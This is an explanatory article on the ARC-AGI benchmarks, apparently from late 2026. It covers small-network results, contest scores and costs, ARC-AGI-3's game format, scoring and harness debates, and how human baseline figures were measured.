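Other researchers trained tiny networks almost entirely on ARC puzzles. The best known is Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model, which won the top paper prize in 2025. It has seven million parameters, and NVARC's network has more than 500 times as many.

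The model starts with the puzzle, a provisional answer, and a set of numbers that serves as working notes. It updates the notes several times, using the puzzle and the current answer, and then uses the notes to revise the answer. It can repeat this cycle up to 16 times, so a small network gets many chances to correct an early mistake. The model scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2.

CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, is smaller still, with 76,000 parameters. It begins each puzzle with random parameters and trains on that puzzle alone, for about 20 minutes on a single consumer graphics card. It learns to reproduce the puzzle's grids from as little information as possible. Describing the grids by their rule takes less information than recording every square separately, and the rule can then generate the missing output. CompressARC solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks and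 about 4% of those in ARC-AGI-2.

These methods improved quickly in 2026. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde reports training a small network from scratch in an hour and a half. The 67 cents covers the whole run, or less than a fifth of a cent for each of the 400 public evaluation puzzles. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a network of 75 million parameters that took just over four hours to train and test on one NVIDIA H100 processor. It solved about 17% of ARC-AGI-2 tasks, or 22% when the company combined eight such networks.

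Both developers measured their own scores on public tasks, which makes their results easier to dismiss than a later one. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that a network of 76 million parameters, also trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the 2026 contest's public leaderboard, which uses hidden tasks. This was higher than NVARC's winning score a year earlier, although NVARC's came from the private set.

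### Scores, costs and the 2026 contest

In the table, "contest" means an offline run on the private tasks, and "verified" means a run that ARC Prize checked on the semi-private tasks. The developers' own figures come from public tasks.

| Type of result | Date | System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contest | 2020 | Best program search | about 20% | – | – |
| Contest | 2024 | ARChitects | 53.5% | – | – |
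| Contest | Late 2025 | NVARC | – | 24.03% | $0.20 |
| Contest | December 2026 | Fields Model | – | 91.25% | at most $0.42 |
| Verified | December 2024 | o3-preview | 75.7% | – | – |
| Verified | May 2025 | o3 | – | 3.0% | – |
| Verified | Late 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | – | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| Verified | Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's loop | – | 54% | $31 |
| Verified | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% | 90.4% | – |
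| Verified | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | over 90% | 92.5% | – |
| Developer's own | September 2026 | Cognizant, single network | 76% | 17% | – |
| Developer's own | 2026 | AlexNot | – | 13.33% | $0.000035 |

Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, won the 2026 contest with a score of 91.25%, and Tufa Labs came second. ARC Prize announced the result on 4 December. Four teams, including these two, passed 85%, the target for the contest's grand prize, which nobody had won before. Chen's score is equivalent to 109.5 of the 120 private tasks. Half-points arise because some puzzles have two test grids, and solving one of them earns half the credit.

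All the winning systems are open source and can run offline. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* gives the contest's computing limit as $50 for 120 tasks, so Chen's system can't have cost more than about 42 cents per task to run. This is far less than the $2 to $5 for which ARC Prize thinks people could do the work.

Nguyen and Trinh, who worked under the same contest limits, describe in detail what those limits allow. A computer with four NVIDIA L4 graphics processors has at most 12 hours to work through the 240 semi-private and private tasks, or about 340 test grids. Qwen3.8-27B can generate about 21 million tokens in that time, or 62,000 for each grid, which is enough for one long attempt at every grid but not for two.

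Their system originally scored 26.81% on the semi-private tasks. To use the time better, they made it start a long first attempt at every grid before any second attempts, and they limited how long it could reason. For a second answer, it wrote a short Python program and checked it on the examples. The score rose to 44.03%, about the same as the unmodified model achieved in ARC Prize's test without a time limit. Most of the rise came from these changes to how the system ran, and some came from training it on its own correct reasoning.

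Nguyen and Trinh did better with Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which has 125 billion parameters divided among many small sub-networks, called experts. It uses only six billion parameters for any one token, but all the experts take up memory. They removed the less useful experts, reducing the number in each layer from 512 to as few as 296, which left room to work on more puzzles at once. With a tool for checking programs, the model scored 56.67%. Chen's system scored almost 35 percentage points higher under the same limits, so the hardware could do much more than Nguyen and Trinh had achieved with good scheduling and a pruned model.

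### What the rise shows

Better underlying models explain part of the progress. Nguyen and Trinh's work on NVARC's network raised its average from 28.96% to only 33.06%, while the two newer Qwen models reached 44.03% and 56.67% on the same hardware. The systems also used different methods, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of model size. Size alone had done little before 2024. In that year's contest, scores on ARC Prize's secondary leaderboard, which allowed large commercial models and about 1,000 times the computing budget, still stayed close to those of the small offline systems.

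People also supplied much of the skill by adapting the systems to the puzzles, for example by deciding that a rotated puzzle would make good practice or that a network should represent positions in two dimensions. Some objected that Poetiq's solver was specific to ARC and might not work elsewhere. Poetiq replied that the solver was specialised but the broader system behind it was meant for general use, though an ARC score can't show whether it works on other tasks.

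Cognizant's network shows that a system can score high on ARC without general ability. It trained only on ARC data and can't read a sentence, yet it solved about 76% of the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks, slightly more than the lower of o3-preview's scores on the semi-private tasks. The network may still have learned to find new rules from a few examples, but only in coloured grids.

It is less clear how much synthetic puzzles help. NVARC trained on them heavily before winning in 2025. But when Nguyen and Trinh continued that network's training, 1,920 real task records raised its score, and adding up to 95,993 synthetic tasks didn't raise it further. Synthetic practice may still be useful, since the network had already trained on millions of samples and the new puzzles didn't closely resemble the real ones. The output had the same dimensions as the input in only 10% of the synthetic pairs, compared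 with 70% in the public evaluation set.

The fall in cost looks like stronger evidence of real learning. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 37.6% at $2.20 per task in late 2025, and the much smaller Qwen3.8-27B scored 42.4% at $0.45 in 2026. Chen's system did far better than Poetiq's loop had a year earlier, at less than a seventieth of the cost per task. If the higher scores had come only from more search on each puzzle, the cost would have gone up.

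But practice also makes a system cheaper to run. A person who has done 10,000 crosswords finishes the next one quickly, and that time doesn't include the years of practice. The cost of an ARC task likewise excludes any practice a model got in training, so a low cost could mean either that the model learns efficiently or that it is well practised.

The tiny networks provide better evidence on this point, because their training material is limited and largely known. CompressARC uses only the puzzle it is solving, so its 20% on ARC-AGI-1 can't come from earlier practice. Among networks trained from scratch, reported ARC-AGI-2 scores rose from 8% in 2025 to 35.69% in 2026. Their designers' knowledge of the format probably accounts for some of that gain, and the scores come from different sets of tasks. Even so, the gain is the clearest sign in these results that machines have become better at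 learning from little data. It is much smaller than the rise to over 90% among systems built on large language models.

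## ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

A grid puzzle gives the solver all the information at once. The examples contain the rule, and the goal is always to fill in the missing output. ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released on 25 March 2026, instead gives the solver a simple video game, and the solver has to play it to find out how it works and what counts as winning. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) presented the games as a way to distinguish AI that can follow instructions from AI that can explore and adapt in unfamiliar situations.

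### What the player sees

The benchmark has 135 games, which ARC Prize calls environments. ARC Prize published 25 as a demonstration, tests companies' models on 55 semi-private games, and keeps the other 55 fully private for its contest. The hidden games are much harder than the public ones and mostly work in different ways, so practice on imitations of the public games should help less than it did with the grid puzzles.

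The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 squares in up to 16 colours. Each game uses some selection of five keys, an undo button and clicking on a square. After each move the player gets a new picture, or a short animation if, say, an object slides across the screen. Nothing else changes until the next move, so quick reflexes don't help. A model can reason at length between moves, because only moves count towards its score.

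The player knows which controls are available but not what they do. The original prompt for language models began "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win", and the rest explained only how to reply. The games contain no letters, numbers, recognisable objects such as keys, or conventions such as green for "go". Their public names are four-character codes, because a descriptive title could give away the idea. Players need only the core knowledge used in the grid puzzles and some intuitive physics, such as gravity and bouncing.

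Each game has at least six levels, starting with an easy tutorial that a player can sometimes finish by luck. In the public game ls20, random moves solve the tutorial about once in 355 tries, according to the foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3*. Later levels get harder by combining what the player has already learned, not by making the same puzzle bigger. ARC Prize checked that a program making up to a million random moves couldn't finish any level after the tutorial. It also checked that the games weren't variations on one another. Two games were probably too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate programs combined.

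### A walk through one game

The public game tu93 has nine levels and is a kind of maze with guards and moving patrols. A new player doesn't know any of this. She sees patches of colour, presses a key, and compares the new picture with the old one. If only one small shape has moved, it is probably the piece she controls. If a key that normally moves her piece does nothing, the piece has probably hit a wall. She also has to guess what she is trying to reach, and she can only be sure once a level ends.

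Guards and patrols give her more rules to discover. Since the game is turn-based, a patrol moves only when she does. Once she has watched it long enough to know its route, she can stop and work out where it will be in three moves. Walls still work the way she learned, so a wrong idea from an early level can cause trouble later.

ARC Prize recorded how GPT-6 Astra played tu93 with a harness called PRO-LONG, which let it write and run code. Astra started with a program that found routes through the maze, then added one with rules for combat and another that modelled the patrols. It also wrote a program that compared its predictions with what happened on the screen.

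ARC Prize wants the games to test four abilities: exploring, working out how the game behaves, choosing a goal without instructions, and planning how to reach it. In a grid puzzle the solver never has to explore or choose a goal.

### How the games are scored

The score depends on *action efficiency*, or how few moves a player needs compared with people. For each level that a model finishes:

level score = (human baseline ÷ model's moves)²

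When the human baseline is 10 moves, a model scores 100% if it also takes 10, 25% if it takes 20, and 1% if it takes 100. Without squaring the ratio of human moves to model moves, a model that took 20 would score 50%. ARC Prize considered this too generous, because it wanted low scores for systems that try everything until something works.

Later levels have more weight, since a player may get through the first by luck. The paper illustrates this with a five-level game, in which level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on, for a total of 15. Suppose a model plays such a game as follows:

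| Level | Share of game | Human baseline | Model's moves | Level score | Points earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/15 | 10 | 8 | 115% | 7.7 |
| 2 | 2/15 | 10 | 10 | 100% | 13.3 |
| 3 | 3/15 | 20 | 25 | 64% | 12.8 |
| 4 | 4/15 | 30 | 60 | 25% | 6.7 |
| 5 | 5/15 | 40 | did not finish | 0% | 0 |
| Whole game | | | | | 40.5% |

The model finished four of the five levels but scored only about 40%, mainly because it didn't finish the last level, which is worth a third of the game, and was slow on the fourth. ARC Prize caps the score for a game at the weighted share of levels finished, so the model couldn't have scored more than 67% even if it had played faster. The benchmark score is the average over all the games.

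The 115% on level 1 is the most a model can earn for a single level. The paper's formula applies this cap before squaring, which would allow 132%, but its text gives 115% as the maximum.

ARC Prize also stops a model that uses more than five times the baseline number of moves on a level, since testing one model can cost tens of thousands of dollars. According to the paper, this makes a negligible difference because a level finished at that pace earns only 4%. That is true of the level itself, but the levels come in order, so a model stopped on level 2 never reaches level 3, where it might have done better.

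ARC Prize changed the scoring baseline soon after the launch. In March, the baseline was the number of moves taken by the second-best of ten first-time players. In April, ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* replaced this with the median among the players who finished the level. If four people finish, the baseline is the third-best result. ARC Prize had found that luck could affect the lowest move counts. On at least one level, players had to make an early choice before they could know which option was shorter, and the wrong choice made the minimum number of moves impossible however well they played afterwards.

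ARC Prize also raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%. Under the old cap, a player who easily beat the baseline on nearly every level couldn't make up for one poor result. Suppose she earns the maximum on the first four levels of a five-level game, then takes 12 moves instead of 10 on the last. She would have scored about 90% before, but now scores 99.8% because the extra credit from the earlier levels almost cancels the loss.

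Under the new cap, an AI could fall a little short of the median player on some levels and still score 100%, although ARC Prize says that a score of 100% means the AI has matched or beaten the median player on every level of every game.

### The gap at launch

ARC Prize announced in March that humans score 100% and frontier AI scores 0.26%. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* pointed out that the two figures weren't on the same scale. The 100% meant that at least two people had finished each game, no matter how many moves they took. The 0.26%, scored by OpenAI's GPT-5.4, was based on the model's efficiency relative to the second-best player, squared. OpenAI later estimated from ARC Prize's logs that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games.

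The announcement therefore exaggerated the gap by making the human score look about twice as high as it would in a like-for-like comparison. Squaring the ratio lowered the best model's score by at most two percentage points. Under the revised scoring, the best model at launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. Any level finished within the move limit earns at least 4%, so the levels it finished can have made up at most an eighth of the total weight. Without the squaring, it would have scored at most 2.5%. The move to a median baseline and a higher cap raised scores by only about half a percentage point for both people and models. The models scored so low mainly because they couldn't finish the levels.

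A more serious objection is that ARC Prize tested the models with no tools and only a minimal harness, although developers normally surround their models with software that helps them. Chollet replied on X that a true AGI shouldn't need people to prepare it for a particular task that ordinary people can manage without help. His reply answers the demand for specially built harnesses, but not the complaint that the minimal harness might leave out something people take for granted, such as memory.

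### Hand-made harnesses

Before the launch, ARC Prize paid researchers to build harnesses using three public games, ls20, ft09 and vc33. A team at Duke University built one that let a model search its record of past moves with Python code. With this harness, the model solved all three games in about as many moves as people needed. ARC Prize then tried the harnesses on the other public games, which the researchers hadn't seen.

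Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a variant of the game tr87 with the Duke harness and 0% without it. On another game, bp35, it scored 0% with or without the harness. The foundation concluded that a specially engineered harness doesn't carry over from games its designers know to unfamiliar ones. The Decoder likewise described tr87 as known and bp35 as unfamiliar.

The paper's own account doesn't quite support this, because tr87 isn't among the three games it names as the researchers' material. If that list is complete, the harness worked on one unseen game and failed on another. That would show that it was unreliable, but not that it worked only where its designers had prepared it. Opus 4.6 received tr87 in the same format with and without the harness, so its 0% without the harness can't have been due to an inability to read the grid.

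Outside developers soon did well on all the public games. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a system called Tycho at 100% in July 2026 and another called Retrodict at 99.9%. Retrodict logs every frame and, before using a move to test a new idea about the rules, checks that the idea would explain everything that has already happened. This is a sensible way to save moves and isn't specific to any one game.

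But the developers report these scores themselves, and they could study the games while building their systems. ARC Prize warns against treating such scores as evidence of progress towards AGI. It released a harness that gets 100% on public games by replaying human players' moves, to show how little a perfect score on them can mean.

### From under 1% to 62.7%

Chollet said in the spring that any rapid improvement in scores would be real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. Scores rose rapidly that summer. The table gives scores on the semi-private games, with "–" where no separate result is available.

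| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| About June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | – |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

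When ARC Prize tested Opus 4.8, it changed the prompt slightly, explicitly inviting models to carry notes forward from one move to the next. It didn't retest the six earlier models because of the expense, which *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* puts at $40,000. Some of those models might have done a little better with the new wording, but the wording can't explain the later jumps in scores. Claude Opus 5 scored 20 times as much as Opus 4.8, and both were tested after the change.

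ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the model finished five public games that no model had beaten before. It scored 30.16% on ARC-AGI-3 at "High" effort, the only setting ARC Prize had time to test, so it might have scored higher at another setting.

Such a large jump could come from better general reasoning or from training on many similar games. Guanghan Ning, who runs a private benchmark of puzzle games called Witness, found some evidence of such training. Opus 5 improved far less over Opus 4.8 on his games than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of one game, built from common mechanics, before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on another that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on the genre, although his test can't show what data Anthropic used. Greg Kamradt, ARC Prize's president, replied that the results don't rule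 out a broader improvement in reasoning, The Decoder reports.

Even if Anthropic did train the model on games, the score might still be meaningful. Practising on thousands of different games could teach a model how to explore an unfamiliar one, which is close to what ARC Prize wants to measure. It could also just teach the model many common mechanics, and the result on Ning's less familiar game suggests that this explains at least part of the score.

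Skill at the grid puzzles isn't enough for ARC-AGI-3, where models have to find the examples themselves. On ARC Prize's *Results* page, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3, and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% and 5.81%. What these models learned about finding rules in static examples helped them little in the games.

### What a model remembers between moves

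GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 surprised OpenAI, because the same model had beaten the video game Pokémon FireRed. OpenAI reviewed the model's attempts and blamed ARC Prize's harness in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

After every move, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning, so the model had to start reasoning again from its earlier moves and the short notes it had written with them. Once this record grew beyond 175,000 characters, the harness also began to drop the oldest moves.

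OpenAI changed two settings to match its own products. It kept the model's reasoning from one move to the next, so the model no longer had to work out the game again on every turn. Instead of deleting old moves, it used *compaction*, in which the system summarises a conversation that has become too long. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced only a sixth as much text.

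In September, ARC Prize added a second test condition with the same two features. Its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* calls this condition the Provider Adapter harness. The Standard harness still carries forward only a model's own notes.

Astra's best run with the Provider Adapter also cost less than its best run with the Standard harness ($18,817 versus $26,098). Across the public and semi-private games it solved both ways, it was 3.66 times faster with the Provider Adapter and used about half as many tokens. So the higher score didn't come from more computation.

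The same cause may explain why Astra, with the Standard harness, scored 35.2% with its reasoning turned off but only 17.5% at "low" effort. Without a private reasoning stage, a model may do more of its thinking in the visible reply, which the harness carries over to the next turn. With the Provider Adapter, which kept the reasoning, Astra scored 96.7% with reasoning off and 98.0% at low effort.

ARC Prize still believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness. This view has some merit, since choosing what to write down is a useful skill, and a worker who takes over someone else's half-finished project has to rely on notes. But the people who set the human baseline could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier, so the Provider Adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people.

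ARC Prize originally objected to harnesses because they let human designers supply knowledge of the games. Retained reasoning and compaction mostly avoid this objection, since they contain no such knowledge and are useful for any long task. The foundation had predicted in an April paper that the most general ideas from harness research would end up inside companies' models. Its example was chain-of-thought prompting, in which the user gets a model to write out intermediate steps. This technique began outside the models and led to OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1.

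Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, attributed Astra's near-perfect result to the surrounding software. The harness explains the 37-point gap between Astra's two scores, but it can't explain the 99.9% by itself. GPT-5.6 Sol had the same kind of memory in OpenAI's experiment and scored only 38.3%, even on the easier public games. With the Standard harness, Astra also scored eight times as high as GPT-5.6 Sol.

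Live Science reported another criticism, that the adapter was proprietary and inaccessible to rival developers. This looked weaker by December, when Google's Gemini 4 Argon had scored 97.5% with its own adapter. A better reason for caution is that ARC Prize can't see the reasoning that the Provider Adapter preserves. It can check and count every move, but it has less evidence of how the model arrived at them.

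### Fewer moves than people

Astra beat the median human finisher on 96% of levels and used 51.7% fewer moves per level on average, with the Provider Adapter and "max" effort. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines in their actions. It thought that even an AI that solved a game would need much more trial and error than a person.

ARC Prize now describes a more all-or-nothing pattern, in which a frontier model generally plays about as efficiently as a person once it has grasped how a game works. These models struggle mostly with working out the rules. Systems that search by brute force still waste moves.

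Astra's notes suggest that it kept the number of moves down by planning in a compact shorthand, which it invented for each game. The shorthand recorded where objects were, how they affected each other, and which moves to make in what order. In the public game s5i5, the player clicks on controls that lengthen, shorten or rotate coloured parts. Astra wrote down each control's coordinates and then planned a sequence of changes in a few symbols per step. It could test a plan against these notes without making a move.

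The human testers had about 20 minutes for each game and no notepad, and they earned a bonus for finishing, not for saving moves. A person in that situation will often press a key to see what happens, because it is quicker than thinking. Astra could reason at length before each move without affecting its score. ARC Prize deliberately left computation out of the score so that it could compare people and machines by how much experience of the game they needed. On that measure, Astra did better than the typical person who finished.

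The comparison changes when cost is included. The run cost $17,332 for 55 games, or about $315 each. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. It also estimated that the energy a tester's brain used would cost less than a tenth of a cent per game as electricity.

The number of moves doesn't include any practice before the test, and neither does the cost of solving a grid puzzle. ARC Prize tries to control for it by keeping the games secret and making them unlike anything public, but it can't tell how many other puzzle games a company's model has already played.

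### The results of December 2026

By the end of the year, several models scored close to 100% with the Provider Adapter. ARC Prize's results page, which runs to 20 November, lists GPT-6.2 at 100.00%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09%, Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72% and Gemini 4 Argon at 97.46%. The page doesn't label the harness, but its figures for GPT-6.2 and Gemini 4 Argon match those Faisal gives for the Provider Adapter, so the other two scores probably come from it as well.

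Faisal also gives Standard scores, which put the models in a different order. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 81.2%, followed by GPT-6.2 Astra with 70.3% and Gemini 4 Argon with 49.8%. Argon lost nearly 48 points without its adapter, while Fable 5.2 apparently lost only about 16. Fable 5.2 seems to be better at playing from its own notes, though it isn't the most successful when each model can use its full memory. The benchmark is close to saturation when models can use their full memory, but Standard scores still separate the best models clearly.

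The public contest ran on the fully private games, again with open-source systems that run offline. Tufa Labs won with 72.56%. The Fields Model team came second with about 71.2%, and NVIDIA's NVARC3 scored about 59.3%, calculated from the margins in the runner-up's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*. None of the 4,923 teams won the $700,000 grand prize.

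These systems improved as quickly as the commercial models. In a trial contest with three hidden games in summer 2025, Tufa Labs came first with only 12.58%. Its program used a small network to predict which moves would change the picture, then explored as many of them as it could. By June 2026, the team was using a small open language model that played by writing and running Python code. This entry, called "The Duck", won ARC Prize's first mid-contest award.

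Contest entries have shown that the games no longer require the largest commercial models. But entrants build their systems specifically to play these games, and ARC Prize tries to keep such systems off its official leaderboard. Their scores therefore can't be used to judge how a general-purpose model would do on a new kind of task.

Alexis Fox, who had worked on the Duke harness, won first place in the contest's paper track with her co-authors. Their method gives a model a complete history of what it has seen and done and lets it search that history with code. The Duke harness had used much the same idea before the launch, when ARC Prize cited it as an example of engineering that didn't generalise.

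### Why ARC Prize doesn't call this AGI

ARC Prize called Astra a "step-function change" in what frontier models can do, but declined to call it an AGI because of the games' narrow scope, fixed goals and deterministic rules.

A player can excel at ARC-AGI-3 without ever dealing with shifting goals or unpredictable results, which many human tasks involve. A shopkeeper who wants more customers, for example, can rearrange the window, cut some prices or stay open later, but she gets no clear signal that she has succeeded. If sales go up, the weather may be the reason, and what worked in May may fail in June. She may also decide that she would rather have fewer customers who spend more.

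In September, ARC Prize said it was considering how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems make better AI systems. By December it had begun work on ARC-AGI-4, with a launch planned for the first quarter of 2027. Faisal reports that the new benchmark will address what the organisers call the "invention gap", using tasks that require coming up with new ideas instead of applying known ones.

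Scoring such a test will be harder. A program can check whether a player has completed a maze, but someone has to judge whether an idea is new and good. ARC-AGI-4 may also conflict with ARC Prize's 2025 rule that AGI has arrived when nobody can find tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI. Most people rarely come up with a genuinely new idea. If ordinary people can't do the tasks, a machine's failure won't show that it lacks an ability they have.

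## How children and adults compare with the models

ARC Prize describes every generation of ARC as easy for people, but the human scores it quotes range from 60% to 100%. They vary so much because they measure different things. *Solvability* is the share of tasks that at least one or two people solved. The *average score* is the share of attempts that succeeded. An *individual score* is what one person would get on the whole test.

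Suppose ten people try the same ten puzzles. Each person solves six, but they fail on different ones, so every puzzle has at least one solver. Solvability is 100%, and the average score and each person's score are both 60%. If six people instead solved every puzzle and the other four solved none, solvability and the average would stay the same, but individual scores would be either 100% or 0%.

A model's score is an individual score, because one system attempts every task. Comparing it with solvability means comparing one system with the combined successes of a group.

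### Internet workers on ARC-AGI-1

*H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024), from New York University, is the largest study of the original puzzles. It recruited 1,729 adults through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. Each person received a random selection of puzzles, usually five, from either the 400 public training tasks or the 400 public evaluation tasks. They had three attempts at each puzzle and learned after each attempt whether it was right. The puzzles had no time limit, and people given evaluation tasks took 29 minutes on average to complete the experiment. Participants earned a flat $10, plus $1 if they had solved a randomly chosen puzzle and described the solution adequately.

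| Public tasks | One attempt | Two attempts | Three attempts | Tasks that at least one person solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 59.9% | 72.6% | 76.2% | 98.8% |
| Evaluation | 47.8% | 60.2% | 64.2% | 98.8% |

An earlier study had put human accuracy at 83.8%, but it used only 40 of the easier training tasks.

The usual figure for the average person on ARC-AGI-1 is 64%. ARC Prize included it in a table when it launched ARC-AGI-2, with a note that all the scores allowed two attempts. But people averaged 64.2% with three attempts and 60.2% with two. About a quarter of the people given evaluation tasks also dropped out early. Counting all their remaining puzzles as failed would lower the three-attempt average to 55.9%, and counting them all as solved would raise it to 68.9%.

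The 98.8% is the share of evaluation tasks solved by at least one of the roughly ten people who tried each. No individual achieved that score, since each person saw at most a handful of the tasks.

Individual results varied widely. Of the participants, 33.8% solved every evaluation puzzle they tried and 16.7% solved none. If everyone had the same 64% chance on each puzzle, only about 11% would solve all five and fewer than 1% would solve none. People who dropped out had tried fewer puzzles, which made extreme results more likely, but too few dropped out to explain the whole difference. The participants must have differed considerably in ability or effort, so the average is a poor guide to any one person's score.

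LeGris and colleagues warn that the average only shows how a paid internet worker typically does at that rate of pay. They consider solvability the more durable measure because it shows what people are capable of. Solvability is a good check that the puzzles are fair, but it is a demanding standard for a single machine, which has to match the best of ten people on every puzzle. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) applied the same distinction between typical performance and capability to people and models on ConceptARC, a related set of puzzles.

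The best evidence about individuals comes from two people who tested the original private tasks and scored 97% and 98%, according to Chollet and colleagues. A capable person can therefore solve nearly all of ARC-AGI-1. But *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the organisers say nothing more about these two people, and that they were probably not typical.

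According to the same post, ARC Prize's human score of 98% for ARC-AGI-1 came from one of these testers. The launch table labels that score "at least 2 humans" and lists the public tasks as its source, which fits the H-ARC study better. In H-ARC, 97.8% of the evaluation tasks were solved by at least one person within two attempts. The label is wrong either way, because neither figure counts only tasks that two people solved.

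People's accuracy rose from 47.8% to 60.2% when they could try again after learning that their first answer was wrong, while a second attempt raised the accuracy of a system built on GPT-4o only from 38.5% to 42.0%. LeGris and colleagues see this as a sign that people are better at correcting themselves. The comparison is somewhat unfair, though, because the GPT-4o system chose its answers by a vote among the programs it had written, so its second answer was the runner-up rather than a response to feedback.

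### The ARC-AGI-2 panel

ARC Prize tested the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles on 407 people in a conference room, with at most 34 present at once. Each session lasted 90 minutes. Participants received $115 to $150 for coming, plus $5 for each task they solved. According to Chollet and colleagues, participants made 13,405 attempts at individual test grids, with any puzzle they looked at for more than five seconds counted as an attempt. The median attempt took 2.3 minutes.

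ARC Prize has published several averages from these sessions. People succeeded in 62% of all attempts, including attempts at puzzles that ARC Prize later dropped. The paper also gives success rates of 66% for test grids and 75% when results are grouped by task. The launch table gives 60%, the figure that Epoch AI and others repeat.

None of these figures is clearly the average for the 120 semi-private tasks on which ARC Prize scores commercial models. The LessWrong post estimates that average from a chart in the paper. About 4.8 of the nine or ten people who usually tried each task solved it, so the average person solved at most 53%. The post suggests that the 75% is higher because it includes the large public training set, which is easier. This is plausible, but the 53% is a rough estimate because it relies on reading a chart and on the average number of people who tried each task.

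The human panel's other score is 100% because ARC Prize kept only tasks that at least two people had solved. According to the LessWrong post, more than 300 candidate tasks failed this requirement.

Some very hard puzzles could have passed selection by luck. If only one person in nine can solve a puzzle, there is about a one-in-four chance that at least two people in a random group of nine will solve it. ARC Prize also measured human accuracy partly on the same attempts it had used to select the tasks, so lucky successes helped a puzzle get selected and also raised its human score. A new group of people would probably do slightly worse.

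On the other hand, the payment scheme probably lowered the average. Participants had a fixed 90 minutes and earned $5 per solution, so they could earn the most by skipping hard puzzles quickly. A skipped puzzle counted as a failed attempt if the person had looked at it for six seconds. The same people might have scored higher with a fixed set of puzzles and more reason to persist.

The ARC-AGI-2 puzzles are probably harder for people than the first generation, as Chollet and colleagues intended, although ARC Prize said at the launch that they kept "the same relative ease for humans". With two attempts, people averaged almost the same score on both generations (60.2% and 60%), even though the ARC-AGI-2 participants earned much more, received a bonus for every solution, and worked on puzzles that ARC Prize had already screened for solvability.

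The foundation's claims about speed are also doubtful. *ARC-AGI-3* says that people need about 30 seconds for an ARC-AGI-1 task and 300 seconds for an ARC-AGI-2 task. In H-ARC, people who solved evaluation tasks spent an average of 97 seconds thinking per attempt, not counting the time they took to draw the answer. For ARC-AGI-2, the foundation's earlier paper gives an average of 2.7 minutes, or about 160 seconds.

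### What "100%" means for ARC-AGI-3

ARC Prize tested the games at a centre in San Francisco on members of the public with varied ages, incomes and jobs. It never mentioned ARC or AI to them. Its announcement gives the number of participants as 458, while the paper reports 486 participants and 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. Participants received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they finished.

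Each person could attempt a game only once. Players could restart the level they were on but couldn't return to earlier ones. Staff asked them to stop after 20 minutes and ended the attempt after 30. These time limits seem to have caused few of the failures, since the median unsuccessful attempt lasted only 5.9 minutes. Most people who didn't finish apparently gave up or moved on to another game.

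ARC Prize excluded the sessions of a small group who rushed through the games and abandoned the harder ones. ARC Prize thought they had misunderstood the payment scheme, but they may have understood it, since finishing several easy games paid more than struggling with a hard one. Excluding them makes sense for measuring what people can do when they try, but it probably raises the average.

The foundation has published 342 plays of the 25 public games. At least two people finished each game, but only 145 of the plays (42%) reached the end. The table shows some of the easiest and hardest games.

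| Game | Plays | Finished | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| r11l | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| tu93 | 13 | 9 | 69% |
| tr87 | 12 | 6 | 50% |
| ls20 | 13 | 6 | 46% |
| lp85 | 54 | 15 | 28% |
| sp80 | 12 | 2 | 17% |
| bp35 | 14 | 2 | 14% |
| All 25 public games | 342 | 145 | 42% |

The total gives extra weight to lp85, which had far more players than any other game. If every game counts equally, the average is 45%. In 15 of the 25 games, most players didn't finish.

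Many of them still learned a lot. Only two people finished all nine levels of bp35, but another four completed eight. Across the public games, players completed 1,614 levels, a little under two-thirds of those in the games they tried.

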